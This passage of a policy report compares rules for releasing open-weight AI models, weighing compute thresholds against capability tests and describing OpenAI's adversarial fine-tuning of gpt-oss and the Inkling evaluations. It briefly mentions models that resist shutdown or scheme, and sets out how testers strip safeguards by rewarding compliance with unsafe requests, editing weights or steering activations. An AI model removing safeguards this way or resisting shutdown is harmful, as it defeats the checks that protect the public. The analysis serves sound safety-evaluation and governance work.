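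The remaining reasons for a lower threshold are that more people have access, use isn't monitored, and the release can't be reversed. These are good reasons, because the score of a fine-tuned model still doesn't account for better techniques that attackers may develop next year. But they justify a smaller reduction than the third part of the argument would if testers had evaluated only the model as released. The framework recommends an overall judgement rather than a specific figure for the reduction.

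That judgement includes how well society can withstand the harm. DNA-synthesis screening, better software security and public awareness all raise the level of capability a society can tolerate. The same model could therefore be above the threshold in one country and below it in another, or move below it as defences improve. This makes sense as an account of risk but is awkward for a release rule, because a developer publishes weights to every country at once, including the least prepared.

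The framework goes further than DeepSeek's policy on testing. It treats adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open release and calls for auditors to have full access to the weights and internal states. Its worst-case evaluation also covers tamper resistance, and the attacks to consider include fine-tuning, editing the weights, steering the activations, pruning (removing parts of the network), quantization (storing the weights less precisely), distillation (training another model on the original's outputs), merging the model with others and inserting backdoors. The framework warns that current safeguards usually fail across this range, and it doesn't specify a passing result.

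For models well below the closed frontier, the framework accepts simpler evaluation and self-governance by developers and users. Models that match the frontier need standardised evaluations, and those that exceed it need the most intensive testing and outside audits. Developers should also retest after a material change in the training data, the tools a model can use or the form of release, so that they don't rely on old results for a changed model.

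The two Chinese documents differ on loss of control. DeepSeek tests for it, but Concordia AI and Z.AI leave it out of their open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

### OpenAI and Meta

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines its thresholds by the harm a model could enable. A model reaches "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before deployment, a High model needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model also needs them during development.

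Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned the model to try to make it more dangerous in biology and cyberattacks. It judged that even the altered model did not reach the High threshold in its Preparedness Framework, and published the weights. OpenAI thus tested the model with its safeguards removed against a threshold defined by harm. By its own assessment, the model had no High capability to guard, so OpenAI didn't need a tamper-resistant safeguard. Had the model reached High, refusal training alone could hardly have satisfied the framework.

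Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, at least until it had reduced the risk, and would not release one that gave significant uplift towards such a scenario. Testers were to account for tools attackers might add when preparing models, but the framework included no separate test of whether safeguards would survive fine-tuning. Meta has since published an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, now in its second version. Concordia AI and Z.AI cite it as an example of developers acknowledging that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped. If monitoring is weak, a developer has to rely more on tests before release.

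### Government frameworks and a proposal for tiers

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a tamper-resistance duty than the company policies do. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk, including open-source ones. The Act presumes systemic risk based on a model's training compute. The Code singles out the same four risks as DeepSeek, except that its category for chemical and biological weapons also covers radiological and nuclear ones.

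Each signatory defines its own "systemic risk tiers", largely in terms of capability, and decides what risk it will accept. In METR's (2025) template for companies, a developer compares its assessment results with the tiers, then judges its mitigations against the measured risk. The Code calls for mitigations that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and tells developers to take their release strategy into account. This is a general tamper-resistance requirement, but it doesn't specify an attack budget, so one signatory could test against an afternoon of fine-tuning and another against a month.

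As Concordia AI and Z.AI explain, the rules also treat anyone who significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk as its provider, with a provider's duties. That might cover someone who removes the safeguards from a dangerous model, but it would do little about an anonymous uploader outside Europe.

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. According to the Bulgarian report, it was the first version to warn that the most powerful models could get around their protections and resist being shut down. For open models, Concordia AI and Z.AI say the framework recommends closer cooperation between developers and open-source communities, with clearer rules on disclosing risks, prohibited uses and security obligations. The recommendations they describe include neither tamper resistance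 nor tests with safeguards removed. They would help a company that downloads a model in good faith, but a list of prohibited uses won't stop an attacker.

*Beyond the Binary* bases its tiers on demonstrated safety and context, and explicitly rejects precedent as a basis for release decisions. This conflicts with DeepSeek's L1, which relies mainly on the fact that someone has already published a stronger model. The proposal calls for rigorous risk assessment and investment in technical safeguards, which is compatible with a tamper-resistance test but doesn't amount to one.

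| Document | What sets the line | Test with safeguards removed | Tamper resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's policy, December 2026 | Best open and frontier models, then red lines | Yes for service guardrails; probably not for refusal training | Only a preference for lasting mitigations |
| *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* | Red lines, with a lower threshold for open weights | Yes, by adversarial fine-tuning and other tampering | Yes, but without a pass mark |
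| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as applied to gpt-oss | Severe harm enabled | Yes, by adversarial fine-tuning | Not below High |
| Meta's Frontier AI Framework, 2025 | Harm that the model would uniquely enable | In part, by allowing for attackers' tools | No separate test |
| EU Code of Practice | Tiers that each signatory defines | Adversarial testing | Yes, but without an attack budget |
| TC260's open-source recommendations | No capability line | No | No |
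| *Beyond the Binary* | Demonstrated safety and context | Risk assessment, method unspecified | Investment in safeguards |

### Comparing a model with its rivals or with the harm

DeepSeek's levels are relative thresholds because they depend on what other models can do. OpenAI's High threshold is absolute because it depends on the harm a model could enable. Some rules combine the two. Meta's rule includes the word "uniquely", so it also depends on what attackers could already do without the model. DeepSeek sorts models into levels by comparing them with other models, then checks those in L2 and L3 against absolute red lines.

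The advantage of a relative threshold is that developers can measure it. DeepSeek can run the same cyberattack test on its own model and on Kimi K3 and see which does better. To set an absolute threshold, it would need to know what score corresponds to real attacks on companies, and nobody has a good way to work that out. Greenblatt and Righetti's two estimates of bioterrorism deaths differ by a factor of ten, and both depend on guesses about how many people would try.

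A relative threshold can also avoid pointless restrictions. An earlier version of METR's (2025) template for EU signatories includes protections against theft of unreleased weights only if the model is at least as capable as some open-weight model already on the market. Protecting a less capable model from theft makes little sense when a thief could download a better one for free.

The problem is that the line moves whenever someone publishes a better model. In the July 2026 test of Kimi K3, K3 reached step 17 of 32 and the strongest American systems reached 28.5, which are realistic numbers for an illustration. Suppose again that a regulator draws a line at step 25, and that over the following year someone publishes a model that reaches step 27 while the strongest closed models rise to 31. The table applies DeepSeek's levels to four possible models at both times, treating this one test as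 enough to determine the level in the cyberattack domain.

| Model's average step | Level in July 2026 | Level a year later | Against a fixed line at step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | L1 | L1 | Below |
| 20 | L2 | L1 | Below |
| 26 | L2 | L1 | Above |
| 29 | L3 | L2 | Above |

If defences haven't improved, the model at step 26 is as useful to an attacker in the second year as in the first, but it now needs only routine evaluation instead of a red-line analysis and committee approval. The model at step 29 no longer needs a documented margin of safety. DeepSeek's red lines might have stopped it from publishing the step-27 model that caused the change, but they have no effect on other companies. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers releasing highly capable open-weight systems. Any of them could raise DeepSeek's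 line, so in practice the least cautious developer sets it.

How soon this happens depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute published an analysis of that lag for cyberattack capabilities on 17 July 2026. *Beyond the Binary* says open models catch up with closed ones in only a few months. If the lag stayed at six months, the best open model would cross any fixed hazard line six months after the best closed model. From then on, DeepSeek could treat models just above the line as L1, so the comparison with open models would have worked as a safety limit for only those six months.

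The lag is also hard to measure. Because the testers used the hosted version of K3, open models may be closer to the frontier than the scores suggest. Comparing a new model with K3 would be unfair if DeepSeek tested one more thoroughly than the other.

As defenders of relative thresholds can argue, the second model often adds little harm if attackers already have a better one, unless the second is much easier to run, as gpt-oss is compared with Kimi K3. Small increases in risk can also add up, which is presumably why DeepSeek records cumulative as well as marginal contributions. But the cumulative estimate is part of its wider risk analysis, and the press accounts don't suggest that a high figure would move a model from L1 to L2.

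Relative thresholds can also be too strict. If no model were much good at manipulating large populations, the best one would still be at L3 in that domain, and its developer would have to document a margin of safety against a danger that didn't exist. Many closed models also refuse to work on cyberattacks, so a company testing one from outside would underestimate its ability, set the frontier too low and put its own model at L3 too early. That errs on the safe side but makes the level depend partly on how strictly a competitor filters requests.

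Fixing the baseline's date is one way to keep the comparison without letting the line drift. OpenAI's April 2025 definition of High capability in biology and chemistry compares what novices can do with a model's help to what they could do with the tools available in 2021, so later releases by other companies can't raise the baseline. That baseline becomes less realistic each year, because someone who wants to make a weapon in 2026 can also use newer tools. But this makes the rule stricter over time, and a regulator can deliberately revise the baseline.

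Competition can lead a developer to loosen even an absolute threshold. The same version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A fixed baseline therefore needs a rule about who can change it and on what evidence. DeepSeek could make its existing levels more robust by using comparisons with rivals only to add scrutiny, so that any model near a red line would get the full analysis even if a stronger one was already available for download.

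## Choosing the trigger: training compute or capability tests

Company frameworks mostly sort models by testing them. The laws that cover the most advanced models start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Either measure could trigger a tamper-resistance requirement.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to estimate the total.

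One starts from the model. For each token (a word or part of one) in the training data, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Many large models activate only some of their parameters at a time, so N can be much smaller than the advertised size. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the short formula is only about 6 percent too low.

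The other method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they achieved. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of peak, the chips would have needed 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which fits the two to four months that large training runs usually take.

Lawmakers like training compute as a trigger partly because developers know the figure early. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the EU's reasoning that training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute in advance. Erben and colleagues think a developer can estimate the total with high confidence between a few days and two weeks before training starts. Nobody can test the model's abilities at that point because it hasn't been trained yet.

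The compute figure is also easy to check. A regulator can ask for both estimates, which normally agree to within a factor of two, and compare them with energy use or a cloud provider's records. Erben and colleagues would treat a tenfold gap as evidence of false reporting. They estimate that 10^25 operations cost roughly $7 million, so a threshold at that level would exempt most small developers.

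Disputes are still possible near the threshold, where one method might give 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.6 × 10^25. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so European officials would often need foreign cooperation to see the records. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, since many of the leading ones are Chinese.

### The lines in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold was still in force in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Developers of models above it must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access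 to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The compute threshold can be wrong in either direction, and the Act allows for both. A developer above it can try to show that its model's capabilities don't pose systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in *Annex XIII* such as the number of parameters and the size of the training data. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* adds that the Act lists the possibility of removing safeguards among the factors that can influence systemic risk. That seems to give the Commission a reason to examine open-weight models more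 closely.

The EU's guidelines exempt providers from certain duties if they publish a model's parameters under a free and open-source licence and don't charge for the model. The exemption ends when the model counts as a systemic risk, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Crossing the 10^25 threshold can therefore change more for an open model than for a closed one.

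California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Most duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

New York's RAISE Act originally used a threshold that combined 10^26 operations with more than $100 million in compute costs. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model and uses revenue to decide which developers count as large. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

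| Law | Compute line | Other conditions | Main duties | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developer can contest; Commission can add models below the line | Evaluate, reduce risk, report incidents, secure the model | Lose the open-source exemption |
| California SB 53 | 10^26, including later training | Over $500 million in revenue for most duties | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Same definition as closed models |
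| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue test for large developers | Publish safety protocols | Same definition as closed models |

Neither state requires a developer to show that safeguards survive fine-tuning. The revenue condition would also be a poor fit for such a duty, because a company that gives its weights away may earn little from them, and low revenue does not make a model safer.

The laws also differ in how easily officials can change the threshold. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold through secondary legislation as technology changes. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed a provision from SB 53 that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

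### Why compute is a poor guide to hazard

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as examples. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, an eighth as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

Suppose efficiency improves threefold each year, and a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations. Reaching the same ability would take about 3.3 × 10^25 operations after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two, and 3.7 × 10^24 after three, which is well below the EU's threshold. A fixed compute threshold would therefore let through a growing number of dangerous models.

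Spending on compute has also grown, and the training compute of notable models increased four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so more models cross any fixed compute threshold each year. Erben and colleagues' forecasts for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

Whether to raise or lower the compute threshold depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year because they want to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That would suit a regulator who wants to examine new capabilities early. A tamper-resistance requirement is meant to prevent a particular kind of harm, so it has to cover the twentieth model to reach a dangerous capability level as well as the first, and the twentieth will probably need less compute. Erben and colleagues acknowledge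 that tracking a fixed capability level would mean lowering the threshold as efficiency improves, but they would do so only as a last resort because it would also cover many older models.

Training compute is an especially weak guide to individual hazards. Erben and colleagues report that it correlates weakly with average performance across many tasks but doesn't reliably predict performance on any one of them. A rule about biological weapons depends on performance on a narrow set of tasks.

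The formula also counts a token about virology the same as a token about cooking. If a developer filters out the 1 percent of its data most useful for making weapons, compute falls by only 1 percent, even though the model may have lost much of the dangerous knowledge. The developer would still have to test whether an attacker could train that knowledge back in.

Other abilities don't show up in the count at all, or barely do:

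- **Distillation.** When a small model learns from a stronger one's outputs, Erben and colleagues' method doesn't count the compute used to train the stronger model. They would also leave out the cost of generating general-purpose synthetic data, although the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data among the methods that improve capabilities.
- **Merging.** If a developer combines ten models that each took 10^25 operations, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, for a total of 10^25. They admit that someone could exploit this.
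- **Reinforcement learning.** The laws count it, but it can add a lot of ability for relatively little compute. DeepSeek spent about 20 percent of R1's compute on post-training to improve its reasoning. A developer who pre-trained a model with 7 × 10^24 operations and then spent a fifth of the total on post-training would finish at 8.75 × 10^24, still under the EU's line.
- **Tools and longer reasoning.** Letting a model reason for longer, search documents or make several attempts can change its risk without any further training, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. Erben and colleagues leave this out because it happens downstream of the developer. With open weights, downstream includes the attacker.

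An attacker can add capabilities to a released model by fine-tuning it, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used for pre-training. The EU has a separate compute threshold for people who modify models, but most fine-tuning falls far below it.

Meta's models illustrate these problems. Llama 3.1 405B is over the EU's compute threshold. Developers rarely publish compute figures, but if Meta trained Llama 3.3 70B on about as much text, the formula gives roughly 6.6 × 10^24 operations, which is under the threshold. Yet in the biology tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, the two models scored within three points of each other on knowledge and, once fine-tuned, on compliance. If both models are dangerous, the threshold fails to cover the smaller one, and if neither is, it covers the larger one unnecessarily. The tests are crude, but their results don't support treating the two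 models so differently.

Mistral Large 2, whose weights Mistral published in 2024, may be another false alarm. Lexis+ reports that the research institute Epoch AI estimated the model's training compute at more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Erben and colleagues think the EU's threshold already covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

### The argument over compute thresholds

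Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which predates the Commission study of the same title, defended training compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny. It argued that compute alone should not determine which safeguards those models need, and that evaluations should help decide.

They also discussed "effective compute", which adjusts the count for efficiency gains. If training methods become three times as efficient in a year, a run of 3.3 × 10^25 operations next year would count as 10^26 in this year's terms. This would keep the threshold from going out of date, but someone would have to measure the improvement. Erben and colleagues say that measuring it experimentally at frontier scale is prohibitively expensive.

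Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued the same year that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her conclusion that such thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She also objected that the thresholds in EU and US policy had no clear scientific basis, and that smaller models often outperform larger ones.

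Erben and colleagues replied to her point by point. They agreed that a threshold needs a clear justification, and theirs was that it should pick out the leading models each year. Their answer to the concern about obsolescence was continuous review of the threshold. They also pointed out that the Commission can designate small but capable models that fall below it. Heim also co-authored this study, so it isn't an independent assessment of the dispute.

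The reply about small models doesn't work well for open weights. The Commission could order changes to a hosted model if it found a problem after launch, but it would have to notice an open-weight model before publication, even though nobody was required to report it. Hooker's objection is therefore stronger here than against the AI Act in general.

Later reviews have generally treated compute thresholds as a compromise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that useful thresholds must balance what regulators care about against what they can measure. CERRE (2025), a European think tank on regulation, warns that training compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. The EU has so far kept its original threshold, despite the advice to raise it.

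### Using capability tests instead

A capability test measures dangerous capabilities directly, so it can catch a small dangerous model and clear a large harmless one. The most developed official proposal is *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre.

The proposal would combine each model's results on public tests, covering subjects such as science, mathematics and programming, into one score. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of test scores that best separate models from each other. In earlier research, three such combinations accounted for 97 percent of the differences between models. A regulator would then compare the score with that of a reference model. The proposal uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example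 but leaves the choice to the authorities.

A model that does badly on individual tests wouldn't have to take the rest, which would save money. An expert group would update the tests, the thresholds and the reference model every six months, perhaps adding private tests so that developers couldn't train on the questions.

This set of tests wouldn't work for tamper resistance as it stands, because it measures general ability. Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves say that coding tests would be ineffective for assessing biological capabilities. A regulator would need a separate set for each hazard domain, but could keep the procedure. It would also have to keep the reference model fixed unless it had evidence that the hazard had changed. Otherwise the threshold would drift, as DeepSeek's levels do.

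Tests have drawbacks too, starting with noise. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the threshold is 60 percent. A model that would get 64 percent right over a very long test has about a 17 percent chance of scoring below 60 percent on this one. With 1,000 questions, the chance drops below half a percent. More questions don't help with the other source of error that Erben and colleagues describe, which is that results change with the wording of the prompt and how the tester lets the model reason.

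Tests also become less useful over time. Once most new models score near the maximum, a test can still clear a weak model but can't measure how dangerous a strong one is. Test questions also leak into training data. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested including part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 and found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

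Good tests for dangerous capabilities need specialists to write them and testers who know how to get the best performance from a model. Scores depend heavily on that effort, since a model can fail either because it lacks an ability or because the tester didn't bring it out. A developer who wants a low score also has ways to get one.

The common objection that test results come too late is less serious for open weights. Regulators worried about accidents inside a laboratory may want to act before training ends, but for a tamper-resistance requirement the irreversible step is publishing the weights. A test between training and release is therefore early enough if the developer allows time for it. The 11 days Moonshot left between hosting Kimi K3 and publishing its weights would be tight for a serious evaluation.

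### Compute first, then tests

The two triggers can work in sequence. Developers would have to run capability tests on models above a compute threshold, then show that the safeguards were durable on any model that crossed the capability threshold. This follows Heim and Koessler's idea of using compute as an initial filter. The AI Act's recitals, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, similarly say that capability benchmarks should supplement the compute threshold.

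The AI Act, however, imposes the full set of duties as soon as a model crosses the compute threshold, and the developer can then use evidence about the model's capabilities to get out of them. For tamper resistance, requiring only the capability test at first seems fairer, because no developer can yet be sure of building a safeguard that lasts. The burden of proof would stay with the developer, so an inconclusive test would count as a reason to require durable safeguards.

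Consider three open models under a rule with a compute line of 10^25:

1. The first took 5 × 10^25 operations, but its developer filtered out hazardous biology and the tests find little dangerous ability. It needs no further safeguards. A rule based on compute alone would have required them.
2. The second took 2 × 10^25 and turns out to be dangerous, so its developer has to prove that its safeguards survive tampering.
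3. The third took 6 × 10^24 and learned much of its biology from a stronger model's answers. It is as dangerous as the second, but nobody has to test it.

The third model is the main weakness of the two-step design. A false alarm in the first step leads to an unnecessary round of testing, while a miss may lead to the release of a dangerous model that can't be recalled. The compute line should therefore be much lower than the compute used to train the first model known to be dangerous. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a line set at a tenth of that model's compute gives about two years before equally dangerous models can be trained below it. After that, the regulator would have to keep lowering the line to preserve the margin.

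A lower line means more models to check, which is why Erben and colleagues want to raise it. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers were about to take effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), too few to test hundreds of models thoroughly. Developers would have to run most tests themselves, with officials auditing a sample and the models closest to the threshold. A short first test in each hazard domain, along the lines Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest, could clear the weakest models quickly and give a university with a small model a cheap way to comply.

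Two further triggers would catch some models that a compute line misses. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. They mean this as a check on false reporting, but it would also catch distilled or very efficient models. Developers usually run general benchmarks anyway, so a rule could also require hazard tests whenever a model's scores matched those of models already above the line.

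The other trigger would be a model's ancestry. A developer who distilled, merged or fine-tuned a model from one above the line would have to test the result, whatever compute it took. EU guidelines already do something similar at a lower level, counting a smaller variant as a general-purpose model if the larger one it came from is one. The ancestry trigger would rely on developers being honest about their training data because, as Erben and colleagues note, an outsider can't easily tell whether a dataset contains another model's output, let alone which model's.

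Compute also has the advantage that developers can estimate it before training starts. Data filtering has to happen before pre-training, so a developer who learns from a capability test that the model needs durable safeguards may have to train it again to use that method. A developer who knows from a compute estimate that the model will face hazard tests can filter the data from the outset, then use the tests to check whether the filtering worked.

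## Measuring what a model can do once its safeguards are removed

A capability trigger works only if testers score the model with its safeguards removed. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it on long-form questions about the stages of making a biological threat, on which human experts score about 20 percent. The release version scored zero because it refused every question. After OpenAI's researchers trained it to stop refusing and to do better at biology, it scored higher than the experts.

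Attackers would use a model with its safeguards removed, so a regulator has to assign the model's tier by worst-case elicitation. This means fine-tuning the model and giving it tools to find the most dangerous performance an attacker could get from it.

Measuring worst-case capability seems right before a release that nobody can reverse, although one objection is that it judges a model by what only a few attackers can do. Once those attackers have altered a model, others can download their copy. But according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, fine-tuning and running the largest models takes substantial computing power and skill, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. A worst-case score is therefore an upper bound, and for a very large model it may be well above typical misuse.

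*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that tests under malicious fine-tuning are uncommon in practice and that it remains unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously.

### The order of the steps

Before changing the model, testers need to decide what kind of attacker they are imitating. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes attackers by six attributes, which are technical sophistication, knowledge of the hazard domain, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. It proposes that developers record these before the evaluation, as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise a developer could run a weak attack, get a reassuring score and then describe that attack as the realistic one.

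The work then goes in this order:

1. Train the model to stop refusing. Until testers do this, a low score could mean either that the model can't do a task or that it won't.
2. Train it further on material from the hazard domain. An attacker with good data could do the same, and so could a legitimate specialist who never intended to make the model more dangerous.
3. Give it the tools an attacker would have, such as a web browser or a command line, and more computation for each task.
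4. Compare the result with human experts, with closed models and with the open-weight models people can already download.
5. Add a margin for what attackers will learn to do after the release.

Testers will try many settings and keep the best. If they choose the settings on the same questions that produce the final score, luck will inflate that score, so they need separate questions for tuning and scoring. They should also fix trivial faults, such as a command that times out, because an attacker would fix them too.

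### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) carried out the first four steps on a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker who could not have built a comparable model from scratch but had machine learning expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and the researchers continued that training with the company's own tools.

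To remove refusals, researchers rewarded a model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser while it reasoned, and gave it public and in-house biology questions. They also wrote laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors, because early experiments had shown that the model lagged furthest behind experts at spotting such errors. They then compared the model with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that doesn't refuse requests, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

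| Biology test | Expert baseline | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge: multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in protocols | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response: long answers on creating biological threats | About 20% | Worse | Within noise of all three |
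| TroubleshootingBench: diagnosing failures in unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 PhD biologists | Worse | Significantly better |

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* gives gpt-oss a 1.2-point deficit on practical knowledge and troubleshooting, which doesn't match the one-point lead here. The deficit may be for the model before its biology training.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, helped run four more tests on subjects ranging from pathogens to virology troubleshooting. The altered model did about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio finished before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so the tests didn't include either model.

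Wallace and colleagues also checked whether training on less biology data had made a difference. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, but not before training o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After the researchers removed the refusals from both models, the two performed about equally well in biology.

The cyberattack tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers trained the model on 264 challenges, mostly at school and university level, and kept the professional-level ones for scoring. They also tested it in five simulated networks, where it had to chain several steps into a complete attack.

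Training improved results on the professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The altered model didn't try to use its browser on 74 percent of the cyber tasks, and browsing turned up something useful only 4 percent of the time. Most of its failures came from misreading time limits, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, which have little to do with security.

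Other ways of improving the model's performance, such as training it on a stronger model's successful attempts or having it choose among several possible next moves, added at most four percentage points. Letting it retry worked better in principle, but it would need an estimated 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. Someone searching downloaded software for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live system would probably be detected.

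A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. None of the tests measures that directly, so Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High in biology and cyberattacks. The altered model generally did worse. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made the final judgement that it stayed below High, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

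### What the gpt-oss test left open

The conclusion depends on how far o3 was below the High threshold, which the study doesn't report. The altered gpt-oss roughly equalled o3 in the SecureBio tests, so if o3 was only just below the threshold in biology, gpt-oss was too. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had begun treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The forum post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* says that developers usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, and the o3 comparison is only a partial explanation.

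The researchers give several reasons they might have underestimated the model's capabilities. Their training sets were fairly small and included no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. They ran the model with simple software, although earlier work had shown that software that tracks progress and delegates to sub-agents can do better. They also didn't train the model on the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out before the original training, which might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning couldn't.

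The score of zero on the simulated networks is hard to interpret. It shows the model lacked important skills in 2025, but a model that narrowly fails on every network gets the same score as one that makes no progress. Since most of the failures were failures of general skills, a better agent could become dangerous in this domain without any training in hacking. Closed models have since improved a lot. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance.

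The comparison with other open models is more reliable. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them. Correcting for that would shrink gpt-oss's lead, which supports the claim that its release added little risk. But the comparison doesn't show whether all four models were already too dangerous, and the researchers say developers should weigh absolute risk too.

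Even perfectly accurate scores would leave the tier uncertain, because the altered model outscored the experts on one test and fell short of them on another. The weakest score would matter most if every stage of making a weapon were essential and the user had to rely on the model for all of them. But a trained biologist might need help with only one stage, in which case the strongest score is the relevant one. A rule therefore has to specify which abilities count in each hazard domain, as well as a threshold score.

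### Inkling

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes another adversarial fine-tuning test, from 2026. The company tested two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, which handle text, images and audio. It says neither is among the most capable models at the frontier.

Inkling's developer tested the model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, general misuse and harmful prompts in 17 languages. Four outside organisations then had early access. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and cyberattacks, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI tested general misuse, and Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users. They found no abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond that of existing open models. Where they looked at safeguards, they did not find them meaningfully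 weaker than those of existing open models.

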